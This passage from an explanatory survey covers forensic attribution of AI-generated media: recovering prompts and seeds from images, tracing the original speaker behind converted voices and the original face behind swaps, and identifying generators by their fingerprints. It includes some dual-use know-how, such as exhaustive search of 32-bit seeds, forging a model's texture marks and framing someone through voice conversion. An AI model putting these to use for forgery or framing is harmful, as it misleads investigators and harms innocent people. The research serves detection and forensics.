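| Mallick and colleagues (PROVE) | 100 pictures made with FLUX.1 dev from prompts on Lexica, a prompt search site | 0.741 (0.621) | 0.470 (0.466) |
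| Li and colleagues (PROMPTMINER) | 50 pictures from the DiffusionDB collection, exact generator unknown | 0.863 (0.782) | 0.545 (0.544) |
| Zhao and colleagues (Prometheus) | 24 pictures from prompt marketplaces, FLUX as stand-in | 0.901 (0.848) | 0.814 (0.776) |
| *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (PromptPirate) | 100 pictures from Stable Diffusion | 0.75 (not tested) | 0.51 (not tested) |

PROVE and PROMPTMINER reproduced the image better than a plain description did, but came no closer to the original prompt. PROVE's advantage also depended on the generator. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the plain description scored slightly higher on image similarity (0.627 against 0.611). Compared with Prompt Stealer, an older method trained on thousands of labelled prompts, PromptPirate produced images more like the originals (a perceptual similarity of 0.40 against 0.37) but prompts further from the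 true ones (0.51 against 0.61).

One of PROMPTMINER's test cases suggests why. The original prompt described a man with glasses reading a newspaper at a table "with a drink". The drink is coffee in PROMPTMINER's recovered prompt, tea in GPT-4o's description, and beer in the output of two other methods. The original prompt didn't specify the drink, so the generator added one. A recovered prompt describes the picture, including the details the generator added, and the picture alone doesn't show which details those are.

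PROVE deliberately omits artists' names, although style terms such as "by greg rutkowski" are common in real prompts, so it cannot show whether a user asked for an imitation of a particular artist.

Prometheus's scores look much better than the others partly because the tests measure similarity on different scales. PH2P, an older method that often returns strings of unrelated words, scored 0.617 on prompt similarity in the same test but only 0.154 in PROMPTMINER's. Zhao and colleagues count a recovery as successful above 0.8, which Prometheus reached for 54–63% of the marketplace prompts, depending on the stand-in. With three pictures in the same style, its success rate rose to 79%, while two simpler methods reached 73% and 75%. Several pictures help because they have the style in common.

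Prompt recovery can still work on a damaged picture because the methods depend on what the picture shows. In the same marketplace test, added noise lowered Prometheus's success rate from 62.5% to 58.3%, and text printed across the image lowered it to 41.7%. An invisible alteration designed to mislead the captioning model lowered it to 27.8%, but the rate rose to 67.9% when the researchers switched to a different captioning model.

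A convincing recovered prompt is not evidence that a picture is AI-generated. Mallick and colleagues also ran PROVE on ordinary photographs and generated new pictures from the recovered prompts. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the new pictures resembled the photographs (0.615 and 0.593 for two collections) about as closely as pictures recreated from generated art resembled that art (0.611).

### Trying every seed

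An analyst can score a candidate seed by comparing the noise it produces with the image's latent. This requires the generator's encoder and its method of generating noise, but not the prompt. Whether the analyst can find the seed this way depends mostly on the number of candidates.

When PyTorch, a programming library used by much image software, generates the starting noise on a computer's main processor rather than its graphics card, it uses only the last 32 bits of the seed. A user can enter a longer number, but seeds that differ by a multiple of 2³² give identical noise, so there are only 4,294,967,296 different starting points. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* found this limit in widely used tools, including ComfyUI and InvokeAI, and in some configurations of the Diffusers library. The reference program for Stable Diffusion 3.5 picked its seeds from only 100,000 values. The researchers generated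 1,000 pictures with seeds from that range and recovered every seed, in about 85 seconds each.

They then collected 895 Stable Diffusion 3.5 pictures with public seeds from CivitAI, a site where people share generated images. About 95% of the seeds were effectively within the 32-bit range, which is small enough to search exhaustively. In a separate test, their method picked out the true seed from among 100,000 random ones for 95% of the pictures (94% for the Large version, 98% for Medium and 100% for Turbo). A full search would find the seeds of about 95% of the collection if the pictures that failed this test are the same ones whose seeds fall outside the 32-bit range, and about 90% if the two groups don't overlap.

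The researchers ran the full search on only 50 of the pictures, all with noise that they knew came from the main processor. It found all 50 seeds and took about 140 minutes per picture on two server processors. The speed follows from the size of the range:

4,294,967,296 seeds / 8,400 seconds ≈ 511,000 seeds per second

At that speed, a full 64-bit range would take the same machine about 1.1 million years.

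### When a match counts as evidence

Some seed always has the lowest score, even for a photograph. An analyst therefore has to know how likely a wrong seed is to score as well as the match did. If q is the chance that a single wrong seed passes the threshold, the expected number of false matches in a full search is:

4,294,967,296 × q

If q, the probability that a wrong seed passes as a match, is one in a million, a search of all 4.3 billion seeds would produce about 4,300 false matches. If q is 1 in 4.3 billion, the search would produce one false match on average, with a 63% chance of at least one. Keeping that chance to one in a million requires a q of about 1 in 4.3 quadrillion.

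That is achievable because each score averages tens of thousands of differences, so the scores of wrong seeds lie very close together. If those scores follow a bell curve, the best of 4.3 billion wrong seeds typically lies about 6.2 standard deviations below their average. A threshold about 8.1 standard deviations below the average would meet the one-in-a-million target. A useful forensic report would therefore state both that the matching seed ranked first and how far its score lies from those of the wrong seeds.

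The published tests suggest that the false-match rate is low, but they do not measure it. In the 50 full searches, none of roughly 215 billion wrong seeds beat the right one. That result alone rules out only a false-match chance above about 6% per search, at 95% confidence. The large gap between the right seed and the runner-up suggests that the real chance is far lower. However, every picture in these tests had a right seed among the candidates, so a court would also want to see what the search returns for photographs and for pictures from other generators.

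### What defeats the seed search

The search fails if the noise came from a different random number generator, which is often the case when a graphics card generates the noise. A small group of CivitAI seeds lay between 2⁴² and 2⁵⁰, and the researchers suspect that these came from another generator. Editing is the other likely cause of failure, especially with tools that redraw part of the picture. JPEG compression alone did not prevent recovery, since the 50 full searches used JPEG downloads. The researchers did not test cropped or resized pictures. Both operations shift or rescale the latent relative to the original noise, so they would probably defeat the search unless the analyst could reverse them.

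An analyst who doesn't know which model made an image has to repeat the search for each candidate model. This may be manageable on a site like CivitAI, where seven models accounted for the 50 most-liked uploads in August 2025. The search is impossible for images from a commercial service that keeps its encoder private.

The researchers propose replacing PyTorch's generator with ChaCha20, a cryptographic one, and using 256-bit seeds. Users could still reproduce a picture by reusing its seed. Making the noise would take about eight times as long, but that step accounts for at most 0.037% of the total generation time. An existing PyTorch security extension would not help, because the mode that accepts a seed keeps the 32-bit limit. When the researchers reported the problem, Hugging Face, which maintains Diffusers, said it planned no immediate change. Most of the other projects they contacted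 had not replied by the time of publication. A fix would not protect pictures already online.

### Detectors that learn the noise

A detector trained on one generator's images should learn the marks left by its decoder and backbone, but it may instead learn features that depend on the starting noise. Zhou, He and colleagues (2025) call this latent prior bias in *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*.

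To test whether detectors rely on the starting noise, researchers trained two detectors on real photographs and pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then kept the generator and the prompt fixed and adjusted only the noise, a little at a time, until the detector classified the picture as real. They found six such pictures for each of 1,000 prompts, and many took only about ten adjustments. Because the generator was the same, its marks should still have been present, so the detectors must have relied partly on something else. But adjusting the noise also changes the picture's content and texture, so the experiment shows that the detectors used features that the noise influences, not that they recognised the noise itself.

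This reliance may be one reason detectors do badly on unfamiliar generators. The weaker of the two detectors was right on 99.3% of pictures in the Stable Diffusion 1.4 test, but on only 50.0% for ADM and 49.6% for BigGAN, two older generators. The ADM and BigGAN tests mix real and generated pictures, so these scores are no better than guessing. The stronger detector, built on CLIP, averaged 79.2% over eight generators.

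Zhou and colleagues then added 6,000 of the deceptive pictures to the training data, labelled as AI-generated. The CLIP detector's average accuracy rose to 94.6%, and its accuracy on BigGAN from 57.5% to 97.3%. The more common remedy, training on pictures with small changes to the pixels, raised the average to 83.5% at best. The weaker detector gained only four points on average and lost 15 points on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the remedy does not suit every detector.

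The improved CLIP detector scored 96.8% on pictures from newer generators, mainly FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3, against 73.5% for the best alternative. This test set appears to contain only generated pictures, because some detectors scored below 1% on parts of it. If so, the score is the share of generated pictures caught and doesn't measure false alarms. On Chameleon, the collection of web images whose photographs all have the same width, the detector caught 33.9% of the generated pictures and wrongly flagged 9.8% of the photographs. It was therefore about 3.5 times as likely to flag a generated picture as a real one, so a flag is weak evidence about any single image.

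### Regenerating the picture

A recovered seed allows a direct test of a suspected prompt. Suppose an investigator finds a prompt on someone's computer that may have produced a picture of a harbour. Without the seed, running the prompt gives a different harbour, and the resemblance is weak evidence. With the right seed, model and settings, the true prompt should reproduce the picture almost exactly, including details that no prompt mentions, such as the position of each boat. A prompt that differs in a single style term should produce visible differences.

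The published studies don't show how often an image can be regenerated from its recovered prompt and seed. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* scored its recovered prompts on fresh seeds to avoid an unfair advantage over rival methods, so its figures measure the quality of the prompts, not how closely the original image can be reproduced.

Regenerating the picture would show that a certain model, seed and prompt can produce it, but not who ran them. Anyone can download the open models, and CivitAI users often publish their prompts and seeds, so a second person could produce the same file later. A low seed is even weaker evidence of who made the picture, because some users type in small numbers by hand and many people may have used the same one.

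## Recovering the original voice, face or picture behind a generated one

A conditioning input can also be a recording or a photograph. If a fraudster speaks through software that makes them sound like a company director, some of their own voice remains in the output. Recovering it can help identify a person, which recovering a prompt or a seed rarely does. Researchers have also tried to recover the original faces behind face swaps and the photographs that generators reworked into new pictures.

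### Why a converted voice keeps its speaker

Voice conversion takes a recording of one person (the original speaker) and produces the same words in the voice of another (the imitated speaker). An encoder splits the recording into a representation of the words and a representation of the original speaker. The software replaces the speaker representation with one computed from recordings of the imitated speaker, and a decoder turns the combination into audio.

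The split is imperfect. The part that should hold only the words also holds some of the speaker's habits, so a little of the original voice passes into the output. Conversion is also designed to keep the speaker's rhythm and emotion, because they make the fake convincing.

Text-to-speech starts from typed text, so there is no original voice to recover. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Expose Your Disguise*, argue that text-to-speech is slower and less expressive than voice conversion, and so less suited to live calls. They attribute the 2024 fraud against the engineering firm Arup to real-time voice conversion. An employee there transferred about HK$200 million after a video call with fake executives.

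### TRIDENT

Their method, TRIDENT, turns a recording into a voiceprint, a list of 192 numbers that comes out similar for recordings of the same person. Ordinary speaker recognition does this too, but on converted speech it mostly picks up the imitated person. TRIDENT starts from the layers of an existing recogniser and adds three branches:

- The method branch learns to tell which conversion program produced the recording, or that none did. Programs hide the original voice in different ways, so the main branch uses this branch's findings. An unfamiliar program should at least resemble a known one.
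- The imitated-speaker branch learns to recognise the imitated person. It operates only in training, where it shows the main branch what to avoid.
- The main branch produces the voiceprint of the original person.

Training minimises this quantity:

loss = recognition loss + 0.1 × (similarity on converted speech − similarity on genuine speech)

The recognition loss is high when the main branch confuses speakers. The similarities are between the voiceprints from the main branch and the imitated-speaker branch. These voiceprints should differ on converted speech, because it involves two people, and match on genuine speech, because it involves only one.

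The researchers trained TRIDENT on recordings of 9,583 people, some genuine and some converted by seven programs published between 2020 and 2024. For the main test, in July 2026, they converted the speech of each of 40 other people into the voices of the remaining 39. TRIDENT then compared each converted recording with a database of three genuine recordings of each of the 40 people.

TRIDENT ranked the original person first for 90.99% of converted recordings (the top-1 accuracy), with an equal error rate of 4.21%. Revelio, the best earlier method, reached 78.91% accuracy with an equal error rate of 6.22%. ECAPA-TDNN, an ordinary speaker recogniser, was right for only 2–11% of recordings, depending on the conversion program, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Without its two auxiliary branches, TRIDENT's accuracy averaged 84.8%, so the branches account for about half of its lead over Revelio.

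The table gives the results of the harder tests. Each figure is an average over the conversion programs in that test.

| Test | TRIDENT top-1 (%) | Revelio top-1 (%) | TRIDENT equal error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 speakers, seven programs | 91.0 | 78.9 | 4.2 |
| The same over a mobile phone call | 79.1 | 64.5 | 10.0 |
| The same over Discord, an internet calling service | 89.5 | 77.2 | 5.7 |
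| 100 speakers, four programs | 81.5 | 67.6 | 5.2 |
| 231 speakers, four programs | 70.1 | 57.1 | 4.6 |
| Four programs absent from training | 71.5 | 64.8 | 9.1 |
| Two programs in succession, same imitated person | 82.3 | 72.7 | 6.7 |
| Same program twice, two imitated people | 89.0 | 74.1 | 5.2 |

For the phone test, the researchers played the speech through a loudspeaker into an iPhone and sent it over a mobile network to a second iPhone. Their main accuracy figure for real-world conditions, 86.0%, combines this test with the easier Discord calls. Over the phone alone, accuracy ranged from 61% to 94%, depending on the program.

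The drop in accuracy with more speakers is larger than it looks, because the larger tests used four of the easier programs, on which TRIDENT had averaged 95.5% with 40 speakers. Differences between recordings may explain part of the drop, since the 231 speakers came from several collections. The right person was still among the top five for 90.8% of recordings.

A fraudster may well use a program that the analyst has never seen. VQVC+ and DDDM appear in both the main test and the test of unfamiliar programs, which allows a direct comparison. TRIDENT was right for 94.4% of VQVC+ recordings and 95.0% of DDDM recordings when it had trained on those programs, but for only 76.9% and 75.9% when it had not.

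The last two rows show tests against an adaptive adversary, who knows the method and tries to defeat it. Converting the speech twice should confuse the method branch or the imitated-speaker branch, but accuracy stayed above 80%. Added noise had little effect until it was strong enough for listeners to notice. At the strongest noise level, TRIDENT still ranked the right person in its top five for 91.5% of recordings, while 30 listeners rated the sound 1.81 out of 5 for naturalness. None of these attacks used TRIDENT itself to find the most damaging change. A skilled adversary could try that, since the researchers published the code and models.

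### A harder public test

Results from an open competition were much weaker. Entrants in the 2024 Source Speaker Tracing Challenge received pairs of converted recordings and had to decide whether both came from the same original speaker. The organisers used 16 conversion programs. Eight appeared in the training data and four more in the development data, and entrants learned of the last four only after the competition. The winning system, described in *Speaker Contrastive Learning for Source Speaker Tracing* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), had an equal error rate of 16.8%. On DiffVC, one of the programs in the development data, its equal error rate was 39.3%, where guessing gives 50%.

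The competition's task was harder than TRIDENT's because both recordings in each pair were converted, while TRIDENT compares a converted recording with genuine ones. An investigator faces the competition's task when trying to link two scam calls to one caller before having a suspect.

### From a voiceprint to a name

TRIDENT can name the original person only if a database already holds that person's voice. If investigators have a short list of suspects from phone numbers or bank transfers, they can rank them by similarity to the recovered voiceprint. Without such a list, they have to search a whole database, which may not include the speaker, and accept only matches that pass a similarity threshold. If nobody passes, they can store the voiceprint and compare it with later suspects.

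TRIDENT's top-1 accuracy rose from 79.8% with one genuine recording per person in the database to 95.9% with twenty. One second of questioned audio was too short to be of much use, and results became reasonable at about five seconds. TRIDENT was trained only on English. It worked on several other languages, but its accuracy dropped notably on Chinese.

Top-1 accuracy doesn't measure how many false matches a search of a large database would return. In the test with 231 speakers, the equal error rate was 4.57%, so at the threshold where false matches and misses are equally likely, 4.57% of wrong people pass. At that threshold, a search of 100,000 voices would return about 4,570 wrong people, usually along with the right one if that person is in the database.

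The same result is more useful when there are few suspects. A match at that threshold has a likelihood ratio of about 21 (95.43 / 4.57). If one of ten equally likely suspects made the call, the prior odds for each are 1 to 9, and a match raises the probability that the matched suspect made it from 10% to about 70%, which is a strong lead but far from proof.

TRIDENT doesn't detect whether a recording has been converted. Given genuine speech, it identifies the speaker, correctly in 98.5% of cases in the main test. An analyst could also run an ordinary speaker recogniser on the recording. If the two systems identify different people, conversion is a likely explanation.

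A conversion service could avoid much of this uncertainty by hiding each user's voiceprint in the speech it converts. *Who is Speaking Actually?* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes VoxTracer, which does this for users who have registered their voices. VoxTracer recovered nearly all identities from 0.74-second clips, even after heavy compression. The hidden voiceprint is closer to a watermark than to a trace, and the method doesn't help when a fraudster uses a converter without it.

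### Swapped faces

Many face-swapping programs work much like voice converters. One network extracts the identity of the imitated person from a photograph. Another extracts attributes such as expression, pose and lighting from the original person's picture, and a decoder combines the two. As in voice conversion, the extracted attributes still contain some of the original person's identity.

In *FACETRACER*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed that facial attributes can reveal a person's identity. They used generated portraits of six invented people who all had nearly the same expression, and ran a program that extracts only facial attributes on 50 pictures of each person. A simple classifier could still tell the six people apart from those attributes with over 99% accuracy.

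FaceTracer is a counterpart to TRIDENT and borrows part of its design from Revelio. One network extracts the mixed identity from the swapped face. A second removes the imitated person's contribution, using a photograph of that person if the analyst has one and a blank image if not. The analyst then compares the resulting list of 512 numbers with a pool of known faces. As with voices, the pool has to include the original person.

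The researchers tested FaceTracer on people who were not in its training data. The table shows how often it ranked the right person first. The last column covers faces that the same program swapped twice, imitating a different person each time. For the last two columns, FaceTracer had photographs of the imitated person both in training and in use.

| Swapping program | Ordinary face recogniser (%) | FaceTracer, no photographs (%) | FaceTracer, with photographs (%) | Swapped twice, with photographs (%) |
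|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiRes | 0.04 | 93.3 | 98.8 | 97.9 |
| FaceShifter | 0.03 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 100.0 |
| SimSwap | 0.03 | 98.7 | 99.1 | 99.3 |
| InfoSwap | 0.09 | 91.8 | 98.0 | 96.0 |

An analyst doesn't need to know who was imitated, because FaceTracer did just as well when it had photographs of the imitated people only during training. It also worked on images from other programs. A version trained only on images from HiRes was right for 92.8% of 1,000 images from six programs. In a small test with 50 images from two commercial apps, it was right for 100% of those from Faceover and 96% of those from DeepFaker.

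These figures are probably too optimistic for police work. The test faces came from CelebA-HQ, a collection of 30,000 celebrity photographs, in which the researchers counted 30,000 identities. If they counted each photograph as a separate person, the pool contained the same photograph that went into the swap. Its matching hair and lighting would have helped FaceTracer, which relies partly on hair and face shape. Police would normally have a different photograph of the suspect. FaceTracer also did poorly on single frames from a standard collection of swapped videos, which the researchers attribute to low resolution. Averaging over several frames improved the results.

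The researchers also attacked FaceTracer with noise calculated to change its output. The attack failed even when the noise was clearly visible, and worked only when they removed the limit on the noise. They show example pictures but give no success rate, so this is weak evidence that a determined adversary would fail.

### Rebuilding the face

*IDRetracor*, by Cheng, Ai and colleagues (2024), goes further and draws a picture of the original person. (It calls that person the "target", while *FACETRACER* uses "source".) A classifier first estimates which swapping program made the fake. It outputs a weight for each of four sets of filters, and the network combines the sets in those proportions:

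final filter = w₁ × filter₁ + w₂ × filter₂ + w₃ × filter₃ + w₄ × filter₄

The combined filters then turn the fake back into a face. This lets one network handle several programs while sharing whatever they have in common. A single network without this feature did worse, ranking the right person first 72.6% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues tested IDRetracor on fakes from four programs, searching for each rebuilt face among 1,000 photographs. The right photograph came first for 85.7% of the faces and was in the top five for 96.0%. Searching with the fakes themselves found the right photograph 5.5% of the time. The 1,000 photographs were the ones used to make the fakes, so this test too is easier than a real investigation.

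IDRetracor also has to be trained separately for each imitated person. The main version works only on fakes of one Chinese actress, and it needed 150,000 training pairs for each swapping program. The researchers trained further versions for another actress and the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo, with similar results. The effort might be worthwhile for a celebrity or a head of government, but it would be hard to train a version for every finance director a fraudster might imitate.

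A rebuilt face is also easy to trust too much, because the network has to invent details that the swap destroyed. A jury might mistake this estimate for a photograph. As a partial check, Cheng and colleagues swap the imitated person's face onto the rebuilt one and see whether the result matches the original fake. A mismatch would be a good reason to reject the rebuilt face, but a match is weaker support because several faces might produce much the same fake.

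### What a perfect swap would imply

Cheng and colleagues state that their method requires the fake to retain something of the original person and to look like the imitated person. If a swap were perfect, many different people would produce exactly the same fake, and no network could identify the original person. The swapped face would be equally probable whoever was underneath, so the likelihood ratio between any two suspects would be 1.

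Cheng and colleagues doubt that a perfect face-swapping program exists yet, but some programs already leave fewer traces of the original. E4S was the hardest of the four programs tested in IDRetracor because it removes more of the original skin colour and expression. FaceTracer did worse on MegaFS and DiffSwap, which don't separate identity from attributes in the usual way. No swapping program in either study is newer than 2023, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

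Even a perfect face swap would leave other evidence of the original person. Most programs replace only the face, so the video may still show that person's hair, ears, hands, clothes and room.

### When the original person is innocent

Recovering the original face or voice identifies the fraudster only if it was their own. That is likely in a live call, because the fraudster has to respond. In a prepared video, the original footage could show anyone.

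FaceTracer acknowledges that an attacker could start from a stranger's picture found online, but argues that this is risky because the picture may carry a watermark, and investigators might find the original and use it to prove that the result is fake. It concludes that attackers who want control over what the person does and says would film themselves. This is plausible for fraud by video call, but less convincing for a single fake picture, where almost any photograph in the right pose would do.

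The same weakness could let someone frame an innocent person. They could convert a recording of that person into a director's voice and send it as a threat. A working tracing tool would then correctly recover the innocent person's voice, so investigators would need other evidence, such as call records, to establish who ran the software.

### Finding the reference picture

When a user gives an image generator a photograph and asks for changes, the original may be a news picture or a copyrighted work. Many generators that do this add noise to the photograph's latent and then remove it under the guidance of the prompt. In the notation used earlier for image generation, they start from:

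zₜ = √āₜ × z_original + √(1 − āₜ) × noise

The user usually controls how much noise to add. The result follows the photograph closely if the user adds a little noise, but keeps only its rough layout if they add a lot.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Origin Identification for Text-Guided Image-to-Image Diffusion Models*, searched a collection for the original behind a generated picture. The obvious approach, training a network to give similar numbers to a picture and its original, worked on pictures from the generator used in training but failed on those from others, because each generator changes a photograph in its own way.

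Their solution is simpler. They convert both the generated picture and the candidate originals into latents with an existing encoder. They then multiply every latent by a single matrix W, which training adjusts so that generated pictures land close to their originals:

distance = ‖W × latent of generated picture − W × latent of candidate‖

The candidate with the smallest distance is the best guess. The researchers prove that a suitable matrix exists and that one matrix can work for different generators. They also built OriPID, a dataset of originals and prompts for training and testing such methods.

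Their method beat similarity-based ones by 31.6% on mean average precision. If each query has one correct original, this measure averages 1 divided by the original's rank, so a method that always ranked the original second would score 50%. The gain is large, but it doesn't show how often the method ranked the original first.

The search can succeed only if the collection contains the original. A picture agency could search its own catalogue this way, and a newsroom its archive. Comparing the original with the edited version also makes it easier to tell which service did the editing, as the test of six commercial services described earlier showed.

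### Detecting pictures made from a picture

Generated images are also harder to detect when the generator works from a reference picture. *Ghosts Beneath Textures* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, July 2026) introduced ConImageGen, a collection of 364,000 images, half of them real and half made by 13 generators. Eight of the generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Midjourney, worked from text or noise alone. The other five (Bagel, Kontext, OmniConsistency, Step1X-Edit and GPT-4o) edited a real picture.

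Many detectors look for irregularities in an image's spectrum, which shows how much fine and coarse detail the image contains. In one study, researchers averaged the spectra of 5,000 images from each generator. Some generators that worked without a reference picture left clear irregularities, but the spectra of edited pictures were much closer to those of real ones.

Existing detectors did worse on edited pictures than on pictures generated without a reference, even after training on both. AIDE, the strongest of the seven published detectors tested, correctly classified 92.0% of images in the tests without a reference picture and 79.8% in the tests with one. On Kontext it was right 50.4% of the time, about the same as guessing, since half the test images were real.

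Detectors also transferred poorly between the two kinds. The seven detectors were right on 50–83% of edited images after training only on images made without a reference picture, and on 50–68% in the other direction. AIDE's results show that the reasons differ by direction. It reached 81.7% on edited images without having trained on any, and more varied training did not help, so edited images themselves seem to be hard. On images made without a reference picture, its accuracy fell from 92.0% to 67.9% when it had trained only on edited images, so the problem there was transfer.

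Part of the difference may be due to the models' age rather than the reference picture. Most of the eight generators that work without a reference picture date from 2022 or earlier, while the five editing models are from 2025, and the researchers note that newer generators tend to leave weaker spectral irregularities.

### DTS-Det

The same researchers built a detector, DTS-Det, that is meant to work on both kinds. It uses the relationships between fine textures in different parts of a picture, because a detector that memorises the fingerprints of known models will fail on new ones.

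The method first strips out most of the picture's content by discarding the coarse detail and filtering the rest, much as camera identification does. A small network then gives each patch of the picture a texture score. DINOv3, a large pretrained image model, processes the whole picture and gives more weight to patches with high scores. A second pretrained model, SigLIP2, detects oddities in the content, and the final result combines the outputs of both models.

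| Test | DTS-Det (% correct) | The two pretrained models without texture scores (%) | Best published detector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConImageGen, training on both kinds | 99.6 | 89.1 | 87.3 (AIDE) |
| ConImageGen, training on one kind and testing on the other | 94.2 | 84.5 | 75.3 (NPR) |
| PicoBanana, edited pictures | 93.2 | 50.9 | 75.6 (NPR) |
| RAID, pictures made without a reference | 94.1 | 63.2 | 76.9 (UnivFD) |
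| Single frames from 11 video generators | 87.3 | 73.8 | 69.3 (UnivFD) |

The texture scores matter most on outside collections, where the two pretrained models did badly without them. PicoBanana is a demanding test because its real images are the originals of the edited ones, so the detector couldn't succeed by learning that fakes show different subjects. On video, DTS-Det classified about 76% of frames correctly for the weakest generators and 95.5% for the best, although it was trained only on still images.

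If one picture in ten is AI-generated and DTS-Det errs equally often on real and generated pictures, then at 99.6% accuracy about 97% of the pictures it flags would actually be AI-generated. At 93.2%, its accuracy on PicoBanana, only about 60% would be.

DTS-Det stayed fairly accurate on degraded images. Strong JPEG compression lowered its accuracy on ConImageGen to 90.9%, and halving the image size lowered it to 91.8%, while AIDE dropped to 58.1% on the halved images. The researchers also passed Bagel's images through another generator, which rewrites many of the traces. DTS-Det was still right on 95.2% of them, while AIDE fell to 49.9%.

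DTS-Det's weakest results came from noise designed to fool detectors. On RAID, its accuracy dropped from 94.1% to 88.1% with faint noise and 78.4% with stronger noise. At the strongest level it was 81.6%, perhaps because such heavy noise is itself a sign of tampering. The noise was designed against other detectors, and the researchers did not test attacks aimed at DTS-Det itself, so these figures are best read as an upper limit on its accuracy against an adversary who had a copy.

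## Marks left by the generator in images, speech and video

A generator leaves marks in its output even without a reference photograph or voice recording. These marks, called model fingerprints, can indicate which model made a file when the prompt, the seed and any reference material are unknown.

### Where a fingerprint comes from

Part of a fingerprint comes from enlargement. The latent for a 512 × 512 picture in Stable Diffusion 3.5 has only 64 × 64 positions, so the decoder has to double the width and height three times. One way to double a row of values is to insert a zero after each value and let a trained filter smooth the gaps. If X(f) is the spectrum of the original row, with f in cycles per pixel, the row with zeros has the spectrum:

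Y(f) = X(2f)

When a decoder doubles the length of a row of pixels by inserting a zero after each value, the row's spectrum changes from X(f) to X(2f), where f is the frequency in cycles per pixel. A filter then passes a share H(f) of the detail at each frequency, giving H(f) × X(2f). Because X(f) repeats whenever f increases by 1, X(2f) repeats whenever f increases by ½. Coarse content near f = 0 therefore appears again near f = ½, the finest detail that pixels can show. A perfect filter would remove this copy, but a trained one leaves a faint, regular grid. Many decoders repeat each value instead of inserting a zero. This has the same effect as applying an extra filter of strength 2 × |cos(πf)|, which weakens the copy without removing it because the strength is zero at f = ½ but not on either side.

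The decoder must also fill in fine detail that the latent doesn't hold, and different decoders do so differently. The backbone leaves its own traces because it fits its training images imperfectly. Xu, Zhang and Shi (2024), in *Detecting Image Attribution for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models in RGB and Beyond*, tried to separate these sources. They trained classifiers to sort real photographs and the output of 12 generators available in March 2024, including DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6 and SDXL. A classifier given only texture and colour statistics was right 92.8% of the time, against 91.0% for the best one given the images themselves. A classifier given only the prompt and a map of which objects were where was right 17.7% of the time, compared with 7.7% for guessing.

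A useful fingerprint should remain detectable when the subject changes, because habits of subject and layout can mislead an analyst. Xu and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures made from everyday captions. It was right for 89.0% of new pictures of that kind, but for only 69.2% of pictures the same generators made from surreal prompts.

Livne and colleagues found that their classifier identifies a picture's generator mainly from fine texture. They took the coarse part of a real photograph, another generator's picture or a flat grey field, and added the fine detail (above a quarter of a cycle per pixel) from a chosen model's picture. The stronger they made the added detail, the more often the classifier named the chosen model, whichever coarse part they used. The effect weakened but persisted after they cut the detail into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and shuffled them, so most of the signal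 is local texture rather than a pattern that spans the picture. The same operation can also crudely forge a model's marks on a picture it didn't make.

### Averages and spectra

The method borrowed from camera identification needs many pictures from each candidate generator, because it averages their residuals and correlates the average with the residual of the questioned picture. The same regular patterns also show up in a frequency spectrum, where a pattern that repeats every few pixels appears as a bright point. Livne and colleagues found that the spectrum of small patches was distinct and stable for each of 25 recent generators.

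Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *One for All*, use spectra to recognise models that were absent from training. Their simulator can imitate the marks of over 1.6 trillion possible generator designs, and they use it to train a fingerprint extractor on real photographs alone. The extractor then tests whether a particular new model made a given picture. On two collections covering dozens of generators, its AUC was 0.94 and 0.83, while an earlier method did no better than guessing. At 0.83, a false match scores higher than a true one about one time in six, so the method is better suited to narrowing down the possible sources than to identifying one conclusively.

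### Reconstruction through a candidate model

Someone who holds a copy of the suspected model can test it directly. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Alteration-free and Model-agnostic Origin Attribution of Generated Images*, built a method called RONAN that searches for the input i with which model M comes closest to the questioned picture x. The distance that remains is the reconstruction loss:

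loss(x) = minimum over i of distance(M(i), x)

If model M made picture x, some input to M, including its random noise, reproduces x exactly. A perfect search for that input would bring the loss, which measures the difference between x and M's output, to zero for pictures M can produce and leave it above zero for all others. Real searches sometimes stop at a poor solution, and crowded pictures are harder to reproduce than plain ones whatever their origin. RONAN therefore divides the loss by the loss under an unrelated reference model, and compares the result with those for 100 pictures that M is known to have made. Across eight generators, from GANs to Stable Diffusion, it recognised 95.7% of a model's own pictures with a false-positive rate of about 5%, a likelihood ratio of roughly 19.

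The search is slow. AEDR, an earlier method by some of the researchers behind *DNA*, skips it and passes the picture through a candidate's autoencoder twice:

r = ℓ₁ / ℓ₂

AEDR passes a picture through an autoencoder twice and computes r = ℓ₁/ℓ₂, where ℓ₁ is the distance between the picture and its first reconstruction, and ℓ₂ is the distance between the first reconstruction and the second. A picture that came from this autoencoder's decoder changes by a similarly small amount both times, so r is close to 1. A picture from another source changes a lot the first time, because the autoencoder moves it closer to the kind of picture it has learned, and much less the second time, so r is far above 1. AEDR then adjusts r for how smooth the picture is.

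In *DNA*, Wang and colleagues use AEDR only to find the model family. If the picture matches exactly one family, a second stage applies the noise-prediction test described earlier to that family's backbones. They tested the method in 2026 on 24 models in six families, from Stable Diffusion 1.1 to FLUX.2. The first stage found the right family for 92.3% of the pictures, and both stages together found the right model for 89.1%. These averages exclude pictures from outside the 24 models.

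The second stage can tell apart models that a classifier working from pictures alone mostly can't. Given the family, it identified the correct version for 95.1% of pictures from the five versions of Stable Diffusion 1. Xu and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from the same five versions, and it was right for 30.2%, where guessing gives 20%. Part of the second stage's accuracy comes from a recovered prompt. A captioning model describes the picture, and each backbone receives the description as a guide. Without any description, accuracy on the five versions fell to 65.5%.

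The method needs the weights of every candidate, which excludes closed commercial services, and its second stage alone takes between 1 and 87 seconds per picture. It also needs an unaltered file. On the Stable Diffusion 2 family, re-saving the pictures once as JPEG at quality 75 lowered the combined accuracy from 96.4% to 9.2%. Almost all of the drop came from the autoencoder stage, since the backbone stage was still right for 82.1% of pictures when given the correct family. A variant that measures the AEDR losses in selected frequency bands raised the combined accuracy to 34.6%. On 100 pictures uploaded to Facebook and downloaded again, the variant was right for 31% and the original method for 3%.

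### Raw-Patch Attribution

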